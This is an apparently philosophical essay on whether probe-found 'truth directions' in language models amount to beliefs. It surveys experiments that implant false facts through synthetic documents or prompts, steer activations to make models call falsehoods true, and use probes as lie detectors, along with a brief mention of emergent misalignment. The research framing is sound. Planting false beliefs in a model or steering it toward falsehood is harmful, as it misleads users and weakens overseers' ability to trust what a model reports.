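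These experiments measured the models' outputs, not truth directions, but the formula for the reduction in loss leads to the same conclusion. In Ravfogel and colleagues' world, only the correct pairs are consistent. Suppose instead that false examples follow a second list that gives every subject a fixed wrong attribute. A model that ignores the first pair has to divide its prediction between the two lists, which gives a loss of H₂(ρ) bits, while a model that uses the first pair to identify the list has no loss. Tracking the list therefore reduces loss by the same amount as tracking the truth did. If the lists are equally common, nothing in the text marks either as true, and a direction that separated them would be more like one that distinguishes two schools of thought.

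### False facts implanted by training

Researchers can also train a model on text that contradicts facts it has already learned. Slocum, Minder and colleagues did this in *Believe It or Not* (2025), using synthetic document finetuning. They had a language model write tens of thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that presuppose a false claim, for example that cakes are usually baked at 450°F rather than 350°F. They then trained Llama-3.3-70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

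The training changed more than the model's direct answers. The model also used the false temperature when the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. It usually stood by that temperature when another model disputed it over several turns, and when the researchers told it that its training had included something false.

To test the model's internal states, the researchers trained a standard truth probe on general knowledge questions and applied it to both the implanted answer and the correct one. For most claims, the probe now classified the implanted answer as true and the correct answer as false. The main exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

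The probe's score changed with the training text while the facts about baking and people's opinions about it stayed the same, so the score does not simply vary with the facts or the opinions. This does not show that the direction represents agreement with the text, because the score would have changed in the same way if the direction represented truth and the documents had misled the model. A person who reads 40,000 convincing articles about hotter ovens may come to believe them, but that belief is still about ovens rather than about the articles. Any theory of content that allows for error has to accept that misleading evidence can change a state's reading.

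The experiment also doesn't rule out that the direction tracks human opinion. The documents described a world in which bakers accept 450°F, so they were also misleading about what people believe. Researchers could separate opinion from truth by writing documents which say that nearly everyone thinks 350°F is correct but that careful measurements have shown the correct temperature to be 450°F. The direction should then favour 350°F if it tracks common opinion and 450°F if it tracks truth.

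The claims about gravity suggest that the direction does not just reflect the most recent text. Pre-training text about gravity is plentiful and fits with much other physics. A model that checks new claims against what it has learned would resist a claim that contradicts this text, but so would a model that only adds up evidence from all the text it has processed.

Slocum and colleagues then asked whether any linear probe could still tell implanted falsehoods from genuine facts. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B and trained probes on these and 20 other topics, leaving out one topic each time for testing. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but failed on all the claims about events after the model's original training data ended and on three of the five claims about plausible but false events before then.

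Slocum and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the model internally represented most of the falsehoods as false. One probe relied partly on features associated with hypothetical scenarios and with how normal a text is, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many words that express surprise. The model may represent an implanted claim as surprising but true.

### Facts supplied only in the prompt

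Telling the model a false claim in a persuasive prompt also reversed the standard probe's classification of most claims. Prompting leaves the weights and the training text unchanged, so the score can't depend on the training text alone. But prompting had a shallower effect on the model's behaviour, and models that had the claim only in a prompt often gave it up when challenged. A standard probe gives similar results for the two methods, even though only one of them produced a claim that the model would defend.

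In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) combined the two methods. They trained a model on synthetic documents about up to 10,000 claims, with the relevant claim in a special tag at the start of each prompt. They wanted the model to treat anything in the tag as a fact, including claims that were not in its training. In 86 per cent of simple tests, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, trained on 10,000 claims, acted on new claims without mentioning that they came from the prompt, compared with 9 per cent for the original model.

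Sutradhar and Roger used a method that translates activations from the middle layers into words, rather than a truth probe, and measured how strongly words like "false" and "wrong" appeared. In the original model, a false claim in the tag made these words much more prominent. In the trained model, they were about as rare as for true claims. The model had not been trained on any document that asserted these claims, so here the measurement cannot be tracking what the training text says about the particular claim. The training had changed which sources the model relies on. However, the model was still easier to talk out of its claims than one trained on documents about them, and the absence of words for falsehood doesn't prove that the model represents a claim as true.

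### Playing Darwin

If the direction tracked what the model's current role would assert, it should respond when a model plays someone with outdated beliefs. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested this with ten historical figures and five general types from past eras. For each character, it compared false statements the person would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, with false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected. Since both kinds are false, a difference in how the direction responds to them should reflect the character and not the truth.

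They scaled the probe's scores so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and ordinary true ones averaged 1. Training Llama-3.3-70B on 300 answers in a character's voice made it identify as the character 98 per cent of the time. Yet scores for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05, to 0.43, while statements that were true and accepted in both periods scored 0.86. When challenged, the model defended the character's false beliefs only 14 per cent of the time. It often stayed in character while backing down, so a loss of the role does not fully explain why it backed down.

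This counts against the idea that the direction tracks whatever the current role would say. The direction probably doesn't track past opinion either, because the scores for the two kinds of false statement stayed fairly close together, and the direction that best separated them was almost perpendicular to the truth direction. But informed people now reject every false statement in this experiment, so the results fit a direction for truth and a direction for present-day consensus equally well.

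The role had a small effect. With every method, including a simple prompt, the character's beliefs scored higher than they would have if the character had made no difference. Open Character Training, a more intensive method that trains the model on a written account of a character's outlook and on its own reflections in character, raised the scores by 0.12. After this training, the model defended the character's false beliefs 62 per cent of the time. It is harder to tell in this case whether the model is still playing a role or has come to hold the character's views.

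The largest shift came from training that involved no historical character. Earlier research found that training a model on narrow examples of bad behaviour, such as harmful medical advice, can make it behave badly in many other ways, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In a Llama model trained like this, false statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities rose by 0.28. Medical advice doesn't cover these events, so the direction was not following new text about them. The training seems to have changed the model's general outlook, which in turn changed how it evaluated particular historical claims.

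### Readings that reverse during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much larger effects of context. They asked Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They supplied either "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer and recorded the activation at that word. A probe trained on these activations separated correct from incorrect answers.

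They then had a user declare an "opposite day" and ask for the opposite of every real answer. After a couple of examples, the probe classified the wrong answers as factual and the right ones as non-factual. The game had changed the answer the model was supposed to give without changing the truth, the training text or human opinion. As in Jayabahu's game, the original training data could not distinguish a direction for factual answers from one for expected answers.

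Lampinen and colleagues used the same remedy, adding opposite-day examples to the probe's training data. Opposite days no longer misled the new probe, but it still reversed during other conversations. In one, the model discussed the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. By then, the probe classified the wrong answers about chakras as factual, while its results for general science questions hardly changed. A conversation about whether the model was conscious had a similar effect, though the right answers there are more debatable. The results were similar whether Gemma had taken part in the conversation or the researchers had supplied a script.

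Two further tests suggest that the model's role caused the changes in the readings. In one script, two language models argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings moved back and forth as Gemma took each side. Science fiction stories containing similar claims changed the readings much less. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model was adapting to a role and that its underlying knowledge had probably not changed.

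Sturgeon and colleagues found only small effects, and it is not obvious why their results differ from these. The position of the statements doesn't seem to explain it. Sturgeon and colleagues put most statements in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues put answers in the model's, but Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements to the model's message. A better explanation may be that a model playing Darwin has to work out what Darwin thought about the aether, whereas the model in the chakra conversation had already made claims about chakras several times. Its answers to unrelated questions stayed mostly accurate. If so, the direction responds more to what the model has recently claimed in a conversation than to the outlook of the person it is playing. Researchers could check this by having a model that plays Darwin discuss the aether at length before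 they apply the probe.

In these conversations, at least, the score does not depend only on truth, the training text or public opinion. The state more plausibly represents what is true according to the current speaker, in which case neither reading in the debate is a mistake. The direction could still represent truth, with the conversation about chakras misleading the model. But the debate makes this less plausible, because it would be odd for the model to be alternately persuaded and unpersuaded each time the speaker changes.

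### Normal conditions

Someone who thinks the direction represents truth could say that only some situations determine its content. In Fodor's example, foxes cause the dog state only in poor light, so one might say that a state's content depends only on what causes it under normal conditions. For a language model, normal conditions could mean plain questions without role-play, implanted documents or opposite days. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) similarly defines a model's "default belief" as what its ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie.

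The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several objections to this move that also apply here. Even if only dogs cause the state in good light, one could say that it means "dog in good light". Likewise, a direction that tracks truth in plain conversations could represent "true, and said in a plain conversation". And even if the state does mean "dog" in good light, that doesn't explain why it still means "dog" in the dark. Similarly, a researcher who calls a direction a truth direction because of how it behaves in an empty prompt has to explain why it still has that meaning in the middle of a conversation about chakras. Normal conditions also make the original problem worse, because plain questions about settled facts are the cases in which truth, text, opinion and role all agree.

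### Statements that nobody has written

Truth and present-day expert opinion are the hardest candidates to separate, because researchers rely on expert opinion to label their statements true or false. Popular misconceptions help only a little, because experts reject them, often in textbooks.

Arithmetic offers a better test. Probably nobody has ever written "48,317 + 26,594 = 74,911", and nobody has had an opinion about it, but it is true and a computer can check it. Researchers could train a probe on statements about cities and apply it to thousands of such sums. If the probe separated the correct sums from the incorrect ones, it could not be matching them to stored sentences or to anyone's beliefs about those sums. Probes have transferred between statements about cities and simple sums, so this result is fairly likely for sums that a model can do reliably.

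Even then, the direction might track the training text in a wider sense. A model learns how to add from text, and Krestnikov's results suggest that it would learn a consistent false rule about as readily as the correct one if both appeared equally often. If every textbook used the false rule, the direction would probably favour sums that fit it. Whether the model would then be wrong about addition or right about a different operation again depends on what the writers meant by "+".

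## What causal interventions show and what they leave open

A direction could perfectly separate correct sums from incorrect ones and still have no effect on the model's output. Interventions test for such an effect by changing an activation and checking whether the output changes as expected if the model were using the information.

Some information that a probe can decode fails this test. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing activations along probe directions usually shifted a model's behaviour in the predicted way. The exception was the expertise of the model's audience. A probe could decode it, but changing activations along that probe's direction did not shift behaviour as predicted. The paper concludes that the model encodes this information without acting on it. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the model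 might use the information along a different direction from the one the probe found.

### Editing the board in an Othello model

The model that learned Othello from lists of moves is the clearest case, because the rules of the game determine exactly how an intervention should change its output. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board.

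In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million randomly generated legal games of Othello. Each game was a list of squares, such as E6, and the model received no rules or picture of the board. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorization can't explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02 per cent when the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

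They then trained probes to report whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20 per cent of squares. A small neural network was wrong about only 1.7 per cent in the best layer, but a probe that powerful might have worked out some of the board for itself. So the researchers edited the board that the probe reported. One edit might go like this:

1. The model processes the first part of a game, and the probe reports the board. Suppose Black moves next, E5 is black, D6 and E6 are white, and C6, F6 and E7 are empty. Black can play E7, which would trap E6 against E5. Black can't play C6, because the line of white discs beside it ends at an empty square.
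2. The researchers choose to change E6 from white to black. If no other lines matter, E7 is now illegal because it traps nothing, and C6 is legal because it would trap D6 against E6.
3. They adjust the activation x for the latest move in small steps, x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x, where L measures how far the probe's report is from the edited board and α sets the size of the step. This continues until the probe reports that E6 is black.
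4. The model computes the next layer. Attention brings in information from earlier moves, which nobody has edited, and this partly undoes the change. The researchers therefore repeat the edit in every later layer.
5. They compare the model's most probable moves with the moves that are legal on the edited board.

If the edited board has eight legal moves, Li and colleagues compare them with the model's top eight predictions. A model that ignored the edit would include E7 and leave out C6, making two errors. Across 1,000 positions, the model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. On 1,000 edited boards that no legal game could produce, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. No game in the training data led to these boards, so the model must have worked out its moves from the edited squares.

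The result holds for more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

The edit shows that the model uses the state but leaves open what the state represents. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes work well on the same network if the labels record whether a disc belongs to the player who moves next, rather than whether it is black or white. Since Black moves next in the example, making E6 black also makes it the current player's disc. Making the same change to the activation on White's turn could separate the two interpretations. If the change means "black", the model should then treat E6 as the opponent's disc, and if it means "mine", as the current player's.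 So interventions can decide between rival contents when those contents imply different moves.

### Use: making a model call a false statement true

Nothing specifies how a language model should behave when one of its beliefs changes. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but their outputs would be quite different. Most experiments therefore use the simplest test of whether a model uses a truth direction, which is to ask it to classify a statement as true or false.

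Marks and Tegmark first looked for the activations that affect whether the model labels a statement true. They gave Llama-2-13B two statements already labelled true or false, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". Then they replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from the same prompt about Toronto, and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". The activations with large effects were at the city's name, the end of the statement and the end of the prompt. They concentrated on the end of the statement, where the model has processed the whole claim but has not yet selected an answer word.

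They trained probes on statements about cities, then shifted the activations for statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Each shift was large enough to turn the average false statement into the average true one, as measured by the probe. They calculated its effect as

effect = (D* − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

where D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". D_true is the value for true statements, D_false the value for false ones, and D* the value for false statements after the shift. An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did genuine truths. Suppose D_true is 0.8, D_false is −0.6 and D* is 0.54. The effect is then 1.14/1.4, or about 0.81. This is the effect they found in Llama-2-70B with a direction from statements about cities and their negations. Shifting true statements the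 other way had an effect of 0.95.

These are large effects, and they carried over from cities to Spanish vocabulary. But Marks and Tegmark also tested a direction for probable wording, derived from text that states no facts. It is a poor probe for truth, yet it worked surprisingly well in the intervention, with an effect of 0.68 on false statements and 0.27 on true ones in Llama-2-70B. They suggest that this may be because true statements in the Spanish test set were nearly always the more probable ones, with a correlation of 0.95. Repeating the experiment with negated statements about Spanish words, where the correlation is −0.89, could test this explanation. A direction for truth should have much the same effect there, while a direction for probable wording should have a weaker or opposite one.

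### Directions for reading and directions for steering

Two probes can classify statements with similar accuracy but differ greatly in how much they affect the model's output. Marks and Tegmark compared two directions in Llama-2-13B, both derived from the same statements about cities and their negations. The direction from logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, had an effect of 0.33 on false statements. The direction given by the difference between the average activations for true and false statements had an effect of 0.85.

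For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers. Truth adds 1 to the first, and sentence length adds the same varying amount to both. The difference between the average activations for true and false statements is (1, 0). The best probe is (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first cancels out the effect of length. But adding (1, −1) to the activation of a false statement also lowers the second number, which truth doesn't affect.

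Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions between these extremes, using the formula

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δ

Here Δ is the difference between the averages, Σ measures how the activations vary among statements with the same label, I is the identity matrix, and λ controls how much that variation counts. In the example, if length contributes a variance of 1, the formula gives the direction (1 + λ, −1). This direction is close to (1, −1) when λ is small and close to (1, 0) when λ is large.

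The paper tested three models from Meta, Alibaba and Google, each with 8 to 12 billion parameters. It compared directions at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, the direction that worked best as a probe changed the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the difference between the averages did, though the latter was a much worse probe.

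A probe that steers badly may still measure well, just as a thermometer measures a room's temperature even though pushing up its mercury doesn't warm the room. The direction for audience expertise might be an example. "The truth direction" can therefore refer to either the difference between the averages or the vector w that a well-fitted probe supplies. If content belongs to the state that the model uses, its vehicle is probably closer to the difference between the averages.

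### Coherence: moving a premise

A direction could pass Marks and Tegmark's test just by making the word "TRUE" more probable. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Truth-value judgment in language models* by changing how a model represents one sentence and measuring the effect on another.

One of their examples asks when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in its winter support the answer "December". The researchers shifted the activations for such premises towards falsity in several layers of Llama-2-13B, then scored the answer along the same direction. Answers that the premises supported became less probable by up to about ten percentage points, and answers that the premises contradicted became more probable. This is what one would expect if the model relied on the direction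 when it drew inferences, whatever word it then output.

The same probes also responded to text that should have made no difference. In Llama-2-7B, probes trained on answers without premises were about as sensitive to an unrelated premise, or to a string of random characters, as to a relevant premise. Adding premises to the training data helped, but irrelevant text still had roughly 40 to 80 per cent of the effect of a relevant premise. If someone's confidence about the shortest day changed this much after they read gibberish, we would hesitate to say that it reflected their beliefs about the seasons.

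### Accuracy: answers that a model takes back

Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a model's verdicts be reasonable given its evidence, not that they be mostly right, because developers control that evidence and could trick a model into "terrible beliefs". They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs help explain why a model performs well. But the cases where a model is wrong can be more informative, because its own view then differs from the researchers' labels.

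Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested whether models retract wrong answers that they have the information to correct. For example, a model asked to name a politician born in New York City might answer "Hillary Clinton". Yang and Jia kept wrong answers of this kind only if the model's replies to separate questions, such as where Clinton was born, showed that it had the information to correct them. They then had the model continue writing after its wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B retracted 26 per cent of these wrong answers, and two other models retracted 11 and 13 per cent.

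Yang and Jia trained probes on correct and incorrect answers to unrelated quiz questions. The probes were poor at predicting whether the new answers were right, but much better at predicting whether the model would retract them. Although trained on factual correctness, they had apparently found something closer to the model's own view. In Chalmers's terms, the model had a standing belief that Clinton was born elsewhere and a momentary judgment that conflicted with it.

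To test whether the judgment affected retraction, they shifted the activation at the last token of the answer. Shifting it towards "incorrect" made all three models retract more than 70 per cent of their answers, right or wrong, and shifting it towards "correct" made them retract almost none. Part of the reason was that the shift affected whether the model kept writing at all. Llama normally stopped straight after 74 per cent of its answers to questions like the one about politicians, but after only 0.2 per cent when the researchers steered it towards "incorrect". They therefore added the word "is" after each answer to make the model continue, and the shift still had a large effect:

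| Share of wrong answers that Llama-3.1-8B retracted | No steering | Towards "incorrect" | Towards "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "is" added | 57% | 97% | 32% |
| After further training on retraction | 85% | 100% | 28% |

With "is" added, only about half of the answers the model retracted under steering towards "incorrect" were wrong. The steering made the model treat whatever it had just output as wrong, without giving it any information about which answers were wrong. We should expect this from an intervention that changes a judgment without supplying evidence.

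The second row of the table bears on teleosemantics. Yang and Jia trained Llama to state whether its answers were correct, then steered it using the direction they had found before this training. The direction still controlled whether the model retracted its answers, and the probe's readings now matched the facts better. Training rewarded correct verdicts, so if the direction survived because it helped produce them, that history could give it the function of tracking whether an answer is correct.

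### Uniformity

These experiments also support some uniformity, because the researchers found each direction using one kind of material and applied it to another. Yang and Jia even tried their direction on school mathematics problems. They picked solutions in which Llama had made a mistake partway through and steered the model towards "incorrect" at that point. In 20 per cent of these cases, Llama took back the mistake and reached the right answer.

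Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria together. They found that large models did well on accuracy and that steering reliably changed their behaviour. Coherence was only moderate, which fits Schouten and colleagues' results. Directions were consistent across subjects when the probe's training data were diverse. The results were especially good for single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Mendozza and Søgaard take these findings to support attributing propositional attitudes to models on some undemanding theories of belief, such as minimal functionalism.

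By these criteria, the states are fairly belief-like, but the evidence about use is still narrow because most experiments test only whether a model calls something true or takes it back. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a more practical test. A user is about to go out in the rain and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends the newspaper, the state guides its advice as well as its judgments about whether sentences are true.

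### The possibility of error

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 that a state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses it in the right way, and the state could misrepresent the property. Harding had grammatical properties in mind, such as whether a noun is singular. Herrmann and Levinstein consider the last condition redundant for belief, because any state that represents truth could assign a sentence the wrong truth value.

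If we already know that a state represents truth, it seems an intervention can show that the state has misrepresented something. If we don't, it cannot, because what counts as an error depends on the state's content. When Li and colleagues edited the model's state for E6 from white to black, the moves in the game still implied that the disc was white. If the state describes the position in that game, the edit made it wrong. But if the state only directs later layers to choose a move as though E6 were black, it describes nothing, so it cannot be wrong.

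The answer about Clinton is a better example of misrepresentation because it doesn't require anyone to edit anything. When the probe classifies the answer as correct and the model doesn't retract it, a mistaken judgment explains why. It also explains why steering the judgment towards "incorrect" makes the model retract the answer. However, the state might record that the model is committed to its answer, whether or not it takes the answer to be true.

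### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede raise this kind of worry about acceptance, such as a lawyer's acceptance of a client's innocence. Like beliefs, acceptances influence what people do, cover many subjects and have to be reasonably consistent with one another. A state could therefore do well on Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria without being a belief. A lawyer who merely accepted a client's innocence would not retract the claim mid-trial either, so Yang and Jia's steering might have changed what the model accepted for the purposes of the conversation rather than what it believed.

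Some results look more like acceptance than belief. Schouten and colleagues found that a version of OLMo-7B trained to follow instructions was more inclined than the base version to treat premises as true, even when they conflicted with its own evaluation. Readings that reverse when a conversation gives a model a new role also look more like acceptance.

Researchers could separate belief from acceptance by telling a model that a user will lose a great deal of money if the answer about Clinton is wrong, without adding any evidence about where she was born. The state behaves like acceptance if the probe's score falls, and more like belief if the score changes only when the prompt includes a passage from a biography. Probing allows such an experiment, so the objection counts against the existing tests more than against the method. Friedman and Duede might agree, since they want researchers to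 combine internal methods with tests of behaviour in many different contexts.

The experiment might not settle the matter, though. Friedman and Duede mention theories on which a person's beliefs are fragmented, with different situations bringing out different beliefs. On such a theory, a score that varied with the context could still measure belief.

### What no internal intervention can decide

Better experiments could separate truth from likelihood, or belief from acceptance, because each of these predicts different behaviour in some situation. But contents that differ only because of facts outside the model predict the same behaviour in every situation, so these experiments could not separate them.

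Let h be an activation, g any change that researchers make to it, and F the rest of the model's computation. The output is then F(g(h)). The twin models of 1750 have the same h and the same F, so they give the same output for every g. One can also put this in terms of evidence. Let R be the result of an intervention, and let A and B be two hypotheses about the content of a state, which differ only in what they imply about the world outside the model. Then

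P(A | R) / P(B | R) = P(A) / P(B) × P(R | A) / P(R | B)

The result depends only on h, g and F, so it is equally probable under both hypotheses, and the last ratio is 1. The experiment should therefore leave a researcher's odds on the two hypotheses unchanged, no matter how many times it is repeated.

The Othello model illustrates this without exotic chemistry. In an imaginary country, people have never played Othello but use the same 60 labels to record how two families claim plots of land. A family takes over its rival's plots by enclosing them in a line. If these records matched Li and colleagues' games move for move, a model trained on the records from the same starting weights would be identical to theirs. Editing its state for E6 would change its predictions in the same way. But an externalist could say that the edited state represents a plot as belonging to the other family, not a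 disc as black. An internalist could answer that both models represent only the pattern that the two practices share. The edit shows that the state stands for which side holds a certain place in an eight-by-eight grid, and that the model's predictions of later moves depend on it. Whether the places are squares on a board or plots of land depends on where the records came from.

The argument assumes that "output" means tokens or their probabilities. If outputs are instead described by their content, the outputs of twin models differ. One model's output is a recommendation to boil H2O before drinking it, and the other's is a recommendation to boil XYZ. Jerry Fodor and Tyler Burge disagreed in the 1980s about whether a scientific explanation of behaviour should take account of differences like this.

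### Fodor and Burge on explaining behaviour

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor argued that sciences classify things by their causal powers, meaning what they can cause. A brain state's causal powers depend on what is inside the head. A scientific psychology should therefore put Oscar and his Twin Earth counterpart in the same category, but wide content puts them in different ones.

Fodor argued that we have to compare causal powers in the same circumstances, just as we compare two people's strength by asking them to lift the same weight. Oscar's desire for a drink leads him to H2O and his counterpart's leads him to XYZ, but Oscar's desire would lead him to XYZ too if he were on Twin Earth. The difference in effects therefore doesn't show that their desires have different causal powers.

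Fodor also gave an example of a difference that scientists in any field should ignore. Suppose we call every particle in the universe an H-particle while a certain coin lies heads up, and a T-particle while it lies tails up. Turning the coin over changes every particle from one kind to the other, but physicists would never need to mention this to explain anything. Some relations to outside things do affect causal powers. For example, whether a rock is a planet depends on whether it orbits a star, and this affects how it moves. But Fodor thought the difference between Oscar's thoughts and his counterpart's was more like the difference between H-particles and T-particles.

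Burge had defended the opposite view in *Individualism and Psychology* (1986). He accepted that the causes of behaviour act locally, but denied that psychologists must classify those causes by local features alone. His main example was the theory of vision, which explains how people see what is around them and why they sometimes fail. Suppose a visual state normally occurs when a person looks at a small shadow, and occasionally when the person looks at a crack of the same size. The state represents a shadow, so it is mistaken when a crack causes it. Now suppose the person had grown up where there were no such shadows and only cracks caused the state. The state would then represent a crack, even if everything inside the person were the same. A theory that left out this difference could not specify when the person sees correctly.

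Burge thought other sciences classify things this way too. A heart is an organ for pumping blood. If an organ with exactly the same physical structure served to pump waste in another animal, biologists would not call it a heart.

Suppose researchers push the twin models' activations for "Water is safe to drink" towards falsity, and both models stop recommending water. Fodor would point out that the same change had the same effect on both planets, so the explanation should mention only what the models share. For him, adding that one model represented H2O would be as irrelevant as adding which way up the coin in his example was. Burge could agree about why the tokens changed, but he would say that researchers also want to know why the model on Earth gave bad advice, and that it did so because it misrepresented H2O as unsafe.

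In a later paper, Fodor argued that explanations like this are too easy. If we describe the advice as being about H2O, then of course it comes from a state that is about H2O. Similarly, if a man has a sister, his sons are her nephews, but having a sister did not let him cause anything new in his sons. This is a good reply if we only need to explain why the advice is about H2O rather than XYZ. It is less convincing if we want to explain why the model succeeds or fails, because that depends on whether its states fit the world.

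Yang and Jia's measurements illustrate the difference. The model's output alone is enough to count how often it retracts its answers, and Fodor's approach is enough to explain why steering changes that number. Calculating what share of its wrong answers it retracts also requires knowing which answers are wrong, which depends on facts such as where Hillary Clinton was born. Fodor could say that calculating this share evaluates the model's behaviour without helping to explain it. Burge would reply that explaining success and failure is much of the point of attributing beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein are closer to Burge, since their reason for requiring accuracy is that true beliefs should explain a model's success. The twin models do equally well on coherence, uniformity and use, but they can differ in accuracy.

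Fodor later changed his mind and argued in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994) that psychology could manage with wide content, partly because real twin cases hardly ever occur. Researchers who steer a model trained on their own community's text are in much the same position, so they can report that the model now treats "Paris is in France" as false without worrying about a duplicate whose "Paris" refers to a different place.

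## Narrow content and what lie detection needs

The twin models of 1750 differ in wide content, and no probe can tell them apart. One reply is that the models may also share content that depends only on what is inside them. A probe could find that content, and it might be all that a lie detector needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* defines narrow content as content that a thinker's intrinsic properties completely determine, so any exact duplicate of the thinker must share it.

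One argument for narrow content doesn't depend on probes. Chemists once explained burning by the release of phlogiston, a substance that does not exist. Putnam's account of "water" doesn't work for "phlogiston", because there was never a sample to point to. Yet the concept helps explain what these chemists inferred and did. The philosopher Gabriel Segal suspects that narrow content also best explains how people reason about real substances, since they would reason the same way whether or not the substances existed.

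### A rule from surroundings to truth conditions

In the 1980s, Stephen White and Jerry Fodor suggested defining narrow content by the job it does. Oscar and his counterpart share something that gives Oscar beliefs about H2O on Earth and gives his counterpart beliefs about XYZ on Twin Earth. In the notation C = f(I, E), holding the internal state I fixed leaves a rule

n(E) = f(I, E)

that takes surroundings E and returns truth conditions. Twins have the same I, so they have the same rule. E includes the place where the thinker acquired the thought as well as the place where the thinker is now. For a language model, the former is mainly the place where people wrote its training text.

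Suppose a user on each planet tells her model that she has filled a flask from a lake, and the model then processes "The flask contains water." In a third case, someone on Earth has secretly replaced the liquid with sulphuric acid. The rule looks like this:

| Surroundings | If the flask holds H2O | If it holds XYZ | If it holds acid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from Earth, H2O in the flask | **True** | False | False |
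| Text from Twin Earth, XYZ in the flask | False | **True** | False |
| Text from Earth, acid in the flask | True | False | **False** |

Each row is a wide content, because it shows what would make the model's state true given where the text came from. The whole table is the narrow content, and both models have the same table.

The bold cells show whether the state is true in the surroundings where it occurs. Philosophers, following Robert Stalnaker, call this the diagonal proposition. It is true when the flask contains the liquid that people called "water" when they wrote the text. The twin models share this truth condition, so a probe that gives them the same score could be detecting one judgment that both make.

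### Descriptions in place of "water"

Chalmers has two replies to the externalist objection besides adding the environment to the interpreter's evidence. He thinks that all mental states have both wide and narrow content, and that narrow content may be enough for many interpretability purposes. This is plausible for predicting what a model will do, since the twin models do the same things. He also suggests that an interpreter who lacks facts about the environment can usually replace "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here" and lose little explanatory power. A log of either twin's thoughts could then include the judgment that the clear liquid around here is safe to drink.

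The description helps only if its own words have narrow content, and they may not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Oscar could have a twin in a place where "liquid" refers to very fine grains of a solid. One could replace "liquid" with another description, but the words in that description might have the same problem. For people, the replacements might end with words for how things look and feel. But a model trained only on text learned "clear" and "wet" the same way it learned "water", so it is hard to see where the replacements would end.

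Chalmers (2002), in *The Components of Content*, works out narrow content without starting from wide content. The thinker considers a detailed hypothesis about what the world is actually like and asks what follows. If Oscar accepts that the liquid in the oceans is XYZ and always has been, he should conclude that water is XYZ, so the narrow content of the thought "water is XYZ" is true in that scenario. This is compatible with Putnam's view that XYZ would not have been water if it had filled the oceans instead of H2O. Putnam takes for granted that the oceans actually contain H2O, whereas Oscar is considering what to believe if they turn out not to.

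The method is hard to apply to animals, which can't consider hypotheses of this kind, but it would be easy to try on a language model. Researchers could tell the model that chemists have found a mistake in every earlier analysis of the oceans, and that the oceans actually contain a different compound. A truth probe could then show whether the model evaluates "Water is that compound" or "The oceans contain no water" as true. Current models have been trained on a lot of text about Twin Earth, so a less famous substance would make a better test.

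### Whether narrow content is content

Fodor worried that nobody could say what a narrow content is, because any English sentence used to express it would have wide content. Stich (2011), in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, quotes him as admitting that he was offering, in a sense, "a 'no content' account of narrow content". Stich thinks narrow content can be expressed after all. He and Valerie Walker proposed putting a sentence in brackets, so that [water is wet] applies to anyone who believes that water is wet and to all of that person's physical duplicates. Oscar and his counterpart then both believe [water is wet], but so does a chemist who understands water very differently, and narrow content was supposed to capture such differences.

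This is less of a problem for language models, because researchers can limit the brackets to copies of one weight file. They could then say that every copy of the file judges [the flask contains water] in a certain conversation, wherever the conversation's text came from. But they could not use the notation to compare two different models. They would also still face Stich's main objection, that psychologists who classified states by narrow content could not state many useful generalizations.

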